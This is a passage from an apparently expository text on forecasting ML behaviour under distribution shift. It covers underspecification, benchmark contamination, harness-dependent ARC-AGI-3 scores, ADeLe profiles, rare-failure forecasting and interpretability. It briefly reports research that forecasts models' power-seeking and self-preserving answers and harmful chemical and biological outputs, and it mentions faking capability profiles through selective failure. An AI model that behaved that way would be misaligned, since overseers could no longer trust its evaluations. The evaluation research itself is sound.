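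*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), a follow-up, reports that when networks' accuracy on new data is linearly related to their accuracy on the original test set, the rate at which two networks give the same answer also follows a linear relationship. Agreement can be measured without labels, so it can be used to estimate accuracy on the new data. As with every method that uses only unlabelled data, the estimate must be wrong for some shifts in the data.

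*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) summarises Mania and Sra's explanation of this regularity, which relies on two conditions. Each case must be about as likely to appear in the new data as in the old, and a weaker model must rarely be right where a stronger one is wrong. The second condition does most to keep the models in the same order. If the stronger model gets right everything that the weaker one does, and more, no change in the proportions of those cases can put the weaker model ahead. Before trusting the line for a new shift, one can therefore ask whether weaker models might be right for different reasons from stronger ones.

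### Where the line breaks

Tissue slides from different hospitals are the clearest exception. On Camelyon17, a benchmark for finding breast cancer in lymph-node tissue, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread, and strongly varying the training images, for instance in colour, only reduced it. Pizzochero and Ratti's tumour detector, which did the same kind of task, lost little performance between its two hospitals, but a different random seed might have given a much worse result.

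A model that is better on familiar data can be worse on new data. Teney and colleagues took ten networks that others had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data and with ten further seeds, which gave 1,000 classifiers. In nearly all of the networks, as the number of passes changed, accuracy at the familiar hospitals and accuracy at the unseen one moved in opposite directions. When the researchers plotted all ten networks together using only the classifiers with ten passes, the trade-off disappeared, and the plot looked like one from an earlier large study that had reported no trade-offs. They found similar trade-offs to some extent on four of five other datasets.

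The models differed little in accuracy at the familiar hospitals, so the trade-off is among nearly equal models. Over a wider range of accuracy, models that do better at the familiar hospitals also do better elsewhere. The trade-off still matters because developers commonly keep whichever version scores best on familiar data. Where the trade-off exists, they discard the version that would do best elsewhere.

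Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the correlation between benchmark accuracy and accuracy on new data can turn negative when the training data contain wrong labels and the inputs contain many features irrelevant to the answer. For a simple linear classifier, they proved a minimum error on new data under these conditions. A user can check the data for both conditions without examining the model's internals. For example, experts can relabel a sample of the training set and count the mistakes.

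### Models that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check for a particular behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't measure. The second column gives the average accuracy of the 50 copies, and the third gives the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical copy was from that average.

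| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Everyday objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

On pixelated images, a copy of the network one standard deviation above the average had 22% accuracy and a copy one standard deviation below had 17%, although the copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test. The correlation between ordinary scores and scores on the altered images was too weak to distinguish from zero. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but differ elsewhere. Breiman's Rashomon effect therefore also occurs in networks of a size that people use.

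Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease in diabetics differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated on every familiar camera type, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera type, but the researchers checked that the smaller sample did not account for the extra variation.

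These results are compatible with a linear trend between old and new accuracy. The models in the ImageNet re-test ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the old photographs, while the copies of ResNet-50 all scored about 76%. The trend can roughly predict how a model with 76% accuracy will do under a shift, but it cannot help choose among 50 models that all score 76%. The spread on Camelyon17 is too large to explain this way, because models with the same ordinary score differed by as much as 45 points under the shift.

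Equal scores can hide such differences partly because some models use shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training and test data but isn't part of the task itself, so it can stop working when conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. That cue is missing when no doctor has yet marked a patient's lesion.

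In the ink example, the doctors may have known things that a photograph doesn't contain, so the ink is useful information in the test data and the most accurate model would use it. Every copy would then learn the same shortcut, and comparing copies would not reveal it. With the pixelated images, the ordinary data gave no reason to prefer one of the 50 copies over another, so their results depended on the random seed. Retraining a model several times and comparing the results is an easy way to detect underspecification, but it misses shortcuts that improve accuracy on the test data. A person has to notice those, just as a person had to recognise that the asthma rule was absurd.

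An instrumentalist can run stress tests on many copies of a model and keep the best one. This works for any shift that someone has thought to test, such as a new camera or a different skin tone.

### Leaked questions and unfamiliar questions

Developers train language models on enormous collections of web text, which can include the test questions themselves, an overlap called contamination. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search of several such collections. One contained 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Finding a question in a collection doesn't prove that a model memorised it.

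A model's score can fall on new questions because the old answers had leaked into its training data, or because it generalises poorly to questions that differ from the old ones. Testing on new questions corrects a score inflated by a leak, but it doesn't make the model generalise better.

*CoEval* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions, then tested it on those and on 100 new questions of the same kind. They compared it with GPT-4o mini, a stronger model.

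| Model | Memorised questions | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before the extra training | 62.5% | 53% |
| Small model after it | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% |

Before it had memorised anything, the small model scored about 10 points lower on the fresh questions than on the public ones, so the fresh questions were harder for it. Memorising widened the gap to 26 points, and the leak accounts for the extra 16. The rest of the improvement was real, because the model's accuracy on the fresh questions rose by 21 points. The model that had memorised the public questions ranked above GPT-4o mini on them but below it on the fresh ones, although a seven-point difference on only 100 questions could be chance.

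Outside the laboratory, researchers have no copy of the model trained without the test questions, so most studies rewrite the questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of problems modelled on GSM8K, a popular school maths benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to lose more. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that scores reflect both memorisation and generalisation from similar examples, and reports that sensitivity to changes in wording correlates with contamination.

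Rewording test questions is an imperfect way to check for leaks, because the answers stay the same. A model that remembers an answer may recognise the reworded question and score just as well. For this reason, *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) treats reworded questions as a harder form of contamination. The study trained models on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, either as published or reworded, and kept the other 659 out of training as a control. Rewording can also lower the score of a model that has never seen the questions, if the new wording is clumsier.

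Rewording test questions doesn't always lower scores. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that it turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and proposes publishing a model's best and worst accuracy across wordings alongside the usual figure. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), most models lost accuracy on paraphrased questions from six benchmarks, but their ranking largely held, as it did for ImageNet.

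Other studies found the ranking of models less stable. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that it was stable on MMLU but less so on SQuAD, a reading test, and AMEGA, a medical one. *Brittlebench* (2026) gives the correlation between rankings before and after 15 kinds of change to the prompt, where 1 means the same order. For questions posed without worked examples, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89 for three types of paraphrase, but only 0.63 for a change involving line breaks, which leaves the subject of the question the same. Correlations can also be low when many models have almost equal scores, because small changes then reorder them.

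To test whether a model can adapt, researchers have to change the method a question requires. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) distinguishes simple changes, which leave the solution method intact, from hard ones, which alter few words but make the old method fail. In an invented example, the original problem asks for the smallest value of x + 9/x for positive x. A standard inequality gives the answer, 6, at x = 3. Replacing the 9 with 16 is a simple change, and the same inequality gives 8. Requiring x to be at least 4 is a hard change. The inequality still gives 6, but only x = 3 reaches that value, so the right answer is now 6.25, at x = 4. A model that solves the simple version has done more than memorise the old answer, but it may still be applying a memorised method without checking that it fits.

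Two more studies support the distinction:

- Spain's distance-learning university compared public questions with a private set. According to UNED's *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, models did slightly better on the private questions, so exposure wasn't the main reason for their high scores. When the researchers prevented the models from answering by recall, accuracy fell by between 10% and 93%, and it fell further on the public questions, which suggests some leakage too.
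- *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes 4,473 tests built from 100 school maths problems. The four models reliably declined to answer when essential information was missing. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, such as somebody giving away more apples than he has, they usually calculated an answer anyway. A benchmark made up only of solvable problems can't detect this.

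Training can also raise a model's benchmark score while making it worse at other questions. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compares a language model tuned by rewarding success on one kind of question with the untuned original. The tuned model did better on questions like those it had trained on, but its advantage shrank as the questions became less similar in meaning, and on the least similar ones it did worse than the original. Teney and colleagues found a similar pattern with tissue slides.

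A falling score can be a good sign if it means that a model has lost memorised answers. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers deliberately put test problems into the training data of small models. Further training on other material diluted the effect of those problems, and could lower the test score by overwriting the ones the model had memorised. The largest model had 344 million parameters, so the result may not apply to current systems. Several of the rewriting studies also tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, so they are better evidence about how to read a score than about how well the newest models generalise.

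### The set-up is part of the score

A score can also change when the questions and the model stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and win. Its scores compare the number of actions a model needs with the number that people needed. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported two scores for the same model on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

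The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model, returns its actions and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them. The two headline scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, so it is fairer to compare them row by row:

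| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching the harness changed the score by 36 to 81 points, while the worst-affected models lost 8 points on GSM1k. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scores 62.7%.

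OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the problem two months earlier. OpenAI staff read GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and noticed that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Correcting both faults raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the same kind of change also produced a large gain for a different model, which supports its diagnosis. The staff reached their explanation by looking at what information the model did and didn't have, without examining its internal values.

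Astra's two scores come from different settings, and neither is the true one. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, while OpenAI says that its own settings match those in its products. A business that builds an agent on Astra with software that discards the model's reasoning should expect a score closer to the lower one. ARC Prize also says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work, and it doesn't claim that saturating the benchmark proves general intelligence.

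### What each inference from a score needs

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and that different types of conclusion need different assumptions. They borrow the approach from psychological testing, where a result on an intelligence test doesn't by itself justify hiring someone. Someone using the approach states the conclusion they want to draw, lists the assumptions it requires, looks for evidence for and against each one, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

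Their main example is the belief that better scores on ImageNet mean better image classification in general. It takes three steps, each with its own conditions:

| Step | Condition | Evidence for ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| From the test photographs to others like them | The test data are independent of the models | Weakened, because developers reused the photographs for years |
| | The photographs are independent draws from one distribution | Nobody can test this directly |
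| | There are enough of them | Good, because resampling changes the scores little |
| From ImageNet to other image benchmarks | Scores stay similar on related tasks and data | Poor for scores, good for rankings |
| | A score on one measure is informative about other measures | Mostly good for rankings |
| From benchmarks to image classification itself | The benchmark captures what matters in the task | Limited, because about 20% of the images have several plausible labels and the benchmark accepts one |
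| | The data represent the classes | Varied poses and lighting, but the curators dropped images whose labels workers disagreed about |
| | The measure reflects success | Doubtful |

The last row concerns ImageNet's usual measure, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five guesses. A model that names the right dog breed and four unrelated objects therefore scores higher than one that names three similar but wrong breeds and two objects in the background.

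Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how accurate they will be elsewhere. A ranking is enough for a developer choosing which design to build on, but a hospital needs to know how many tumours the best model will miss, which it can't learn from a ranking.

The framework is more useful for finding the weak step in an argument than for fixing it, because its condition for moving to other benchmarks is close to the conclusion it is meant to support. Knowing that scores stay similar on related data requires testing on related data, and deciding which data count as related raises the same difficulty as deciding where the tested domain ends.

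General conclusions from low scores also require further evidence. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 entries were submitted to predict how 15-year-olds were faring from surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best entries reached 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. To conclude that such outcomes are unpredictable, sociologists would also need to show that the models were varied enough, the dataset was large enough and the survey covered the relevant facts about each family.

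Acting on a score also requires a decision rule that reflects the real benefits and drawbacks, treats subgroups fairly and does not harm the wider system. A rule that sent home every patient whom the pneumonia network rated as low-risk would have failed the first condition by sending home patients with asthma.

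## Statistical forecasts of results on tasks a model has not been given

A benchmark score is an average, so it doesn't show which questions a model will get right. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and that score gives the same forecast for the easiest problem as for the hardest. The line relating old scores to new ones also forecasts only averages, and it requires other models' scores on the new test. Some researchers therefore try to forecast individual answers from a description of the question, still without looking inside the model.

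### Rating what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) present one such method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for rating a question. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe, and five cover knowledge, from natural science to everyday facts. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", and each step up should mean that about a tenth as many people could answer. A nineteenth measure is how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

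Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They had GPT-4o do the rating, because a person needs about a minute per rating and doing it all by hand would have taken thousands of hours. Five authors also rated a sample of 900 cases and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Their ratings agreed well with GPT-4o's, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. This shows that GPT-4o applies the scales much as their designers do, but not that the scales capture what makes a question hard for a language model.

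### From ratings to an ability profile

The researchers gave the questions to 15 language models, ranging from the old and weak Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. They worked out each model's ability on each scale separately:

1. Choose a scale, such as knowledge of natural science, and a level, such as 4.
2. Keep only the questions rated 4 on that scale and no higher than 4 on any other, so that no other demand is greater.
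3. Calculate the share of these questions that the model got right, and repeat for the other levels.
4. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to the shares. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve passes 50%.

The 18 abilities make up the model's profile. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should answer about half the questions at that level correctly, and more at level 3.

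A model's ability depends less on the mix of questions than its score does. Llama correctly answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 questions behind that curve. If the test had repeated its 699 hardest questions 500 times each, the score would have fallen below 40%, but the share of correct answers at each difficulty level, and therefore the ability, would have stayed the same. The profile therefore handles one kind of distribution shift, a change in the proportions of familiar cases.

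Ability scores are less informative at the top of the scales. To make every curve fall eventually, the researchers added an artificial point at which every model scores zero on level 20 and gave it half the total weight in the fit, so an ability score above 5 partly reflects that choice. They acknowledge that they had few good questions at level 5 and beyond, which are the ones that would show where the strongest models fail.

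### One question worked through

Zhou and colleagues illustrate forecasting with a model whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question whose demands on the same scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure, because the second ability is too low. To turn this into a probability, suppose that each curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(1.5 × (demand − ability))),

where the 1.5, which sets how steeply the curve falls, is invented. The question's greatest demand is on the second scale, so the second curve applies. At demand 4 and ability 2 it gives 1 / (1 + e³), or about 5%. An easier version of the question, with a second demand of 2, would have a 50% chance, and a model with an ability of 5 on that scale would have an 82% chance on the original.

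The calculation is harder when several demands are near the model's limits. If a question has demands of 1, 2, 4 and 2, the same as the model's abilities, each curve gives a 50% chance of success. If the model had to meet all four demands and each was independent of the others, its chance would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If strength in one ability could make up for weakness in another, its chance could be above 50%. The profile alone isn't enough to tell which of these applies. Zhou and colleagues describe a formula that forecasts directly from the profile, but they recommend training a separate predictor on the demand ratings, and their main results come from such a predictor.

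### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

For each model, they trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to forecast from a question's 19 demand ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's wording. One was a random forest that received an average of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how words are used. The other was a small language model that they fine-tuned for the task. Fine-tuning took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, whereas the forest using demand ratings took four seconds on a laptop chip.

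The table gives the area under the curve, as in the pneumonia and tumour studies, here measuring how well the forecasts rank questions the model got right above those it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The calibration error in brackets is the average gap, in percentage points, between the forecast chance of success and the share of questions the model got right. Both figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

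| Questions to forecast | Demand ratings | Word vectors | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.84 (4.3) |
| Tasks left out of the predictor's training | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.79 (7.5) |
| Benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.48 (11.4) | 0.69 (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned model did. Their advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. We would expect this if the ratings describe something that makes questions hard in general, while the other predictors rely partly on wording specific to each benchmark.

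The forecasts still got worse on unfamiliar benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. The area under the curve fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1 and from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to a shortage of very difficult questions and gaps in the combinations of demands that their benchmarks cover. They hypothesize that better coverage would restore the accuracy seen on familiar tasks. If they are right about the shortage, the same questions would probably be even less useful for forecasting the results of the stronger models released since.

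The tests may also overstate how well the method works. The 20 benchmarks came from only nine sources, so leaving one out of the training data could still leave very similar ones in. The researchers also discarded more than a quarter of their original 21,996 questions, whereas people's everyday requests aren't filtered this way. They discarded questions mainly because GPT-4o judged them ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, or because two grading models disagreed about an answer.

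*Nature* published a later version of the 2025 preprint in 2026. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, which was involved in the work, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest figures for those two models in the preprint are areas under the curve of 0.88 and 0.87, but these are for familiar tasks and don't measure the share of forecasts that are correct. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the areas are 0.83 and 0.82. There seems to be no independent replication yet.

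### Explanation or summary

Zhou and colleagues claim that their method offers causal explanation as well as prediction, and the project's page, *ADeLe v1.0* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), describes the models' profiles as "comprehensively explaining what they can and cannot do". The argument is that a profile lets us work out how a model's chance of success would change if the question changed, as in the worked example. Profiles also separate influences that an average score mixes together. In this study, abilities on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason at length did better on logic and, more surprisingly, on questions about other people's minds, although the benchmarks had only about 300 of those.

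An ability is defined by results, which is an argument against treating it as their cause. To say that a model failed a level-4 question because its ability is 2 comes close to saying that it failed because it usually fails such questions. Molière mocked this sort of explanation with a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The evidence for the causal claim is also indirect, because Zhou and colleagues took their questions from existing benchmarks, where hard and easy questions differ in many ways at once. A stronger test would change one demand at a time and check whether success changes as the model's ability profile implies.

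The profile seems to partly explain why some questions are harder than others for a given model, but otherwise it only summarizes results. It contains nothing about how the model produces an answer, so it can't be used to predict a failure whose cause isn't on the scales. For example, GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software that passed it the games, yet the games' demand ratings would be the same whichever software was used. Zhou and colleagues also mention that a dishonest developer could use the published scales to make a capable model fail selected questions, giving it a believable but false profile.

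A profile also covers only what a model can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) addresses how to measure propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. Zhou and colleagues expect propensities to need different scales, because both extremes of a trait such as caution can be bad.

### How well people forecast success

Most people who use a chatbot rely on their own expectations instead of a trained predictor. Zhou and colleagues review four studies of how good those expectations are:

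- Nicholas Carlini found in 2024 that people did only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would succeed.
- Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan found in the same year that people who had seen some of a model's answers tended to overestimate how it would do next, particularly with larger models and high stakes.
- Another 2024 study, by some of ADeLe's developers, found that people's predictions became less reliable as the systems became more capable.
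- Steyvers and co-authors found in 2025 that reading a model's explanation of its answer didn't enable people to tell whether the answer was right. Longer explanations made them more confident either way.

One plausible reason is that people expect a model's abilities to go together as a person's do. Someone who can solve university mathematics problems can also add, but the language models of that period could solve such problems and still make mistakes in basic arithmetic. The studies don't show how well people would forecast the results of current models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reading a model's profile may help people forecast its results. This would be worth testing, since a random forest's forecasts help only people who have access to one.

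### Predictability as a goal

Several of ADeLe's developers had already argued in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that predictability should take priority over performance. By predictability they mean how well people can anticipate results that matter, such as whether an answer will be correct or a journey safe. They imagine six self-driving systems that each succeed 62.5% of the time overall. System A's success depends on how winding the road is, and system B's on how foggy it is. Systems E and F follow no obvious pattern. An owner of A can avoid most failures by keeping it off winding roads, but an owner of E has no similar way to avoid them.

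The proposal also covers responsibility. If a delivery robot loses a parcel, the proposal gives less weight to whether someone can explain the failure afterwards than to whether anyone could have anticipated it. It notes that a company's legal liability for harm can depend on whether the harm was foreseeable.

Predictability isn't enough on its own, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, and there is a trade-off between predictability and performance. The right balance depends on how much harm a failure would do. A translator who checks every sentence would probably prefer a program that is right 90% of the time, with random errors, to one that is right 62.5% of the time, under known conditions, while a passenger in a self-driving car would prefer the system whose failures are predictable.

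The paper distinguishes its aim from that of interpretability. It seeks a second model that forecasts the first one's success, not a mechanistic account of how the first one works. This is instrumentalism applied to predictions about a model, and it has instrumentalism's usual difficulty, because the second model also has a tested domain and its users would have to judge whether a new request lies inside it.

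### Rare behaviours at the scale of deployment

Some failures are too rare for an ordinary test to catch. If a model gives no harmful answer to 1,000 test requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be 0.3%, since a model with that rate would pass the test about one time in twenty. Deployed language models handle billions of requests a day, so a rate of 0.3% could mean millions of harmful answers daily.

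*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts rare failures from small tests. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request it refuses once still has some chance of producing a harmful answer later. The researchers call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it by repeating the request many times, or by calculating how likely the model is to output a particular harmful text. Unlike a record of passes and failures, these probabilities can show that some requests came closer than others to producing harm, even if none did.

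They then rank the test requests and extrapolate from the ten with the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples, suggests that if p is the highest probability expected among n requests, log(1/p) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. In an invented example, the highest probability is 1 in 10,000 among 100 requests and 1 in 100 among 1,000, so log(1/p) in base 10 has halved from 4 to 2. Halving it again for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of 1 in 10 among 10,000 requests and about 1 in 3 among 100,000.

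Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50. But the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

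Statistical forecasts include the total risk across many requests, which can be high even when the risk from each request is low. If 100,000 independent requests each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

This method extrapolates to more cases, not to new kinds of cases. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, and say they study only the change in number. In their experiments, one language model wrote both sets from the same prompt. Real attackers change their approach when a model refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for it.

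The forecast can be wrong even if the distribution of requests never changes, because the test may miss a rare kind of request. Suppose that one request in 10,000 uses a trick that almost always works, and that other requests hardly ever succeed. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of not including the trick, in which case the ten highest probabilities will give no sign of it. Yet about ten of the next 100,000 requests will use it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail. Their experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but nobody can check this by direct testing.

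They also propose using the method while a model is in service, by tracking the highest elicitation probability among real requests and forecasting how long the model can keep running at low risk. Developers could then act before the first harmful answer, though the forecast would still depend on the kinds of request people had already sent.

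## Using a model's internal workings to predict its behaviour on new inputs

Forecasts built from test results, like ADeLe's, require no knowledge of what happens inside a model. Interpretability researchers study a trained model's internal computations to find out how it produces its outputs. If an explanation is worth more than a good record, their work should let people predict behaviour that can't be predicted from that record.

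### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out almost the whole procedure that one small transformer uses. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained it on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The trained network in effect places each number on five dials. On dial k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. The five values of k are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add b, the network turns each dial further by b's angle, using the school identity

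cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for sines. It then gives every possible answer c a score, which is approximately a weighted sum over the five dials of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

and outputs the answer with the highest score.

For 100 + 50, the answer 37 makes a + b − c equal to 113, which is a whole number of turns on every dial. All five cosines are therefore 1, and if the dials count equally, the score is 5. The neighbouring answer 36 scores −1.97. One dial would not be enough to separate right from wrong answers clearly, because on the first dial alone the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. With all five dials, 45 scores only 1.40.

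No cosine can exceed 1, and because 113 is prime, each of these equals 1 only for the right answer. The right answer therefore has the highest score for every pair, including the 8,900 or so that the network never trained on. Like the derivation of the circle count, the mechanism covers cases that nobody tried. It also lets us predict the effects of changing the network. If we removed every dial but the first, we should expect the network to confuse answers that are eight places apart, such as 37 and 45. In a test of this general kind, Nanda and colleagues found that removing the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

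This is among the best explanations of a network, but it has limited value for prediction because anyone can run all 12,769 pairs and check the answers. The pairs left out of training were also a random sample from the same set, so the network's success on them is not evidence of how it would perform under a distribution shift.

The explanation was more useful during training. The network got all its training pairs right early on, but its accuracy on other pairs stayed low. It began to generalise only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a late jump called grokking. The training score was the same before and after the jump. Nanda and colleagues used the mechanism to measure how well the network would do with only the five key frequencies, and this improved steadily before the jump. They could build this measure only after explaining the finished network.

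An explanation of one network may not fit another that gives the same answers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that a simpler type of network uses about half as many frequencies as there are numbers in the modular system, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. It also describes findings that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images, also uses periodic features and trigonometric identities when it learns modular addition from images.

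### 270 models and two rules

Inspecting a network matters more when its test score fits several rules that disagree about new cases. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, set up this situation on purpose. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit all the training data:

- Accept a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
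- Accept it only if the brackets are also properly nested, so that no bracket closes before one has opened.

Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()))". They disagree about ")(", which has one bracket of each kind in the wrong order. The training data contained no strings like this, and the researchers used 1,000 of them as the new test.

All 270 models scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On the new ones, 66 models accepted everything, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one. They must have used a different method on familiar strings, because the first-bracket rule accepts half of the strings that a model should reject. That rule was probably left over from early training, and more testing on familiar strings could not have revealed that the models would switch to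 it on new ones.

Li and colleagues then looked for a sign of the nesting rule inside the models, using only familiar strings. At each position in a string, a transformer gathers information from other positions, and its attention heads determine how much weight each position gets. When the model had reached the end of the string, some heads gave clearly different weights to the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones so far, which breaks the nesting rule. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it made this distinction on at least 80% of the strings where it could.

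No one-layer model had a hierarchical head. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. However, only 68% of the models that rejected most new strings had such a head, so using it to predict rejection would miss many cases.

To test this on models left out of the fitting, the researchers compared three ways of forecasting which models would follow the nesting rule. The table gives the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance. In the last column, the forecaster had seen no model with both the same number of layers and the same weight decay as the one being forecast. Weight decay is a setting that pushes a network's weights towards zero during training.

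| Basis of the forecast | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In familiar settings, predictions of a model's behaviour based only on how its developers had trained it were more accurate than predictions based on its internal workings. In unfamiliar settings, predictions based on training were little better than guesses, while those based on internal workings kept about two-thirds of their advantage over chance.

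The researchers repeated the study with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and the other rule moves the first auxiliary. The rules agree about "The cat will chase the birds that can sing", but for "The cat that can swim will sleep" the incorrect rule gives "Can the cat that swim will sleep?" The forecast was weaker in this study, with an area under the curve of 0.76. Of the 59 models with a head that attended to the main verb, 76% mostly followed the correct rule. The published figures imply that about 40% of the 20 models without such a head also did.

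### A sign that forecasts without causing

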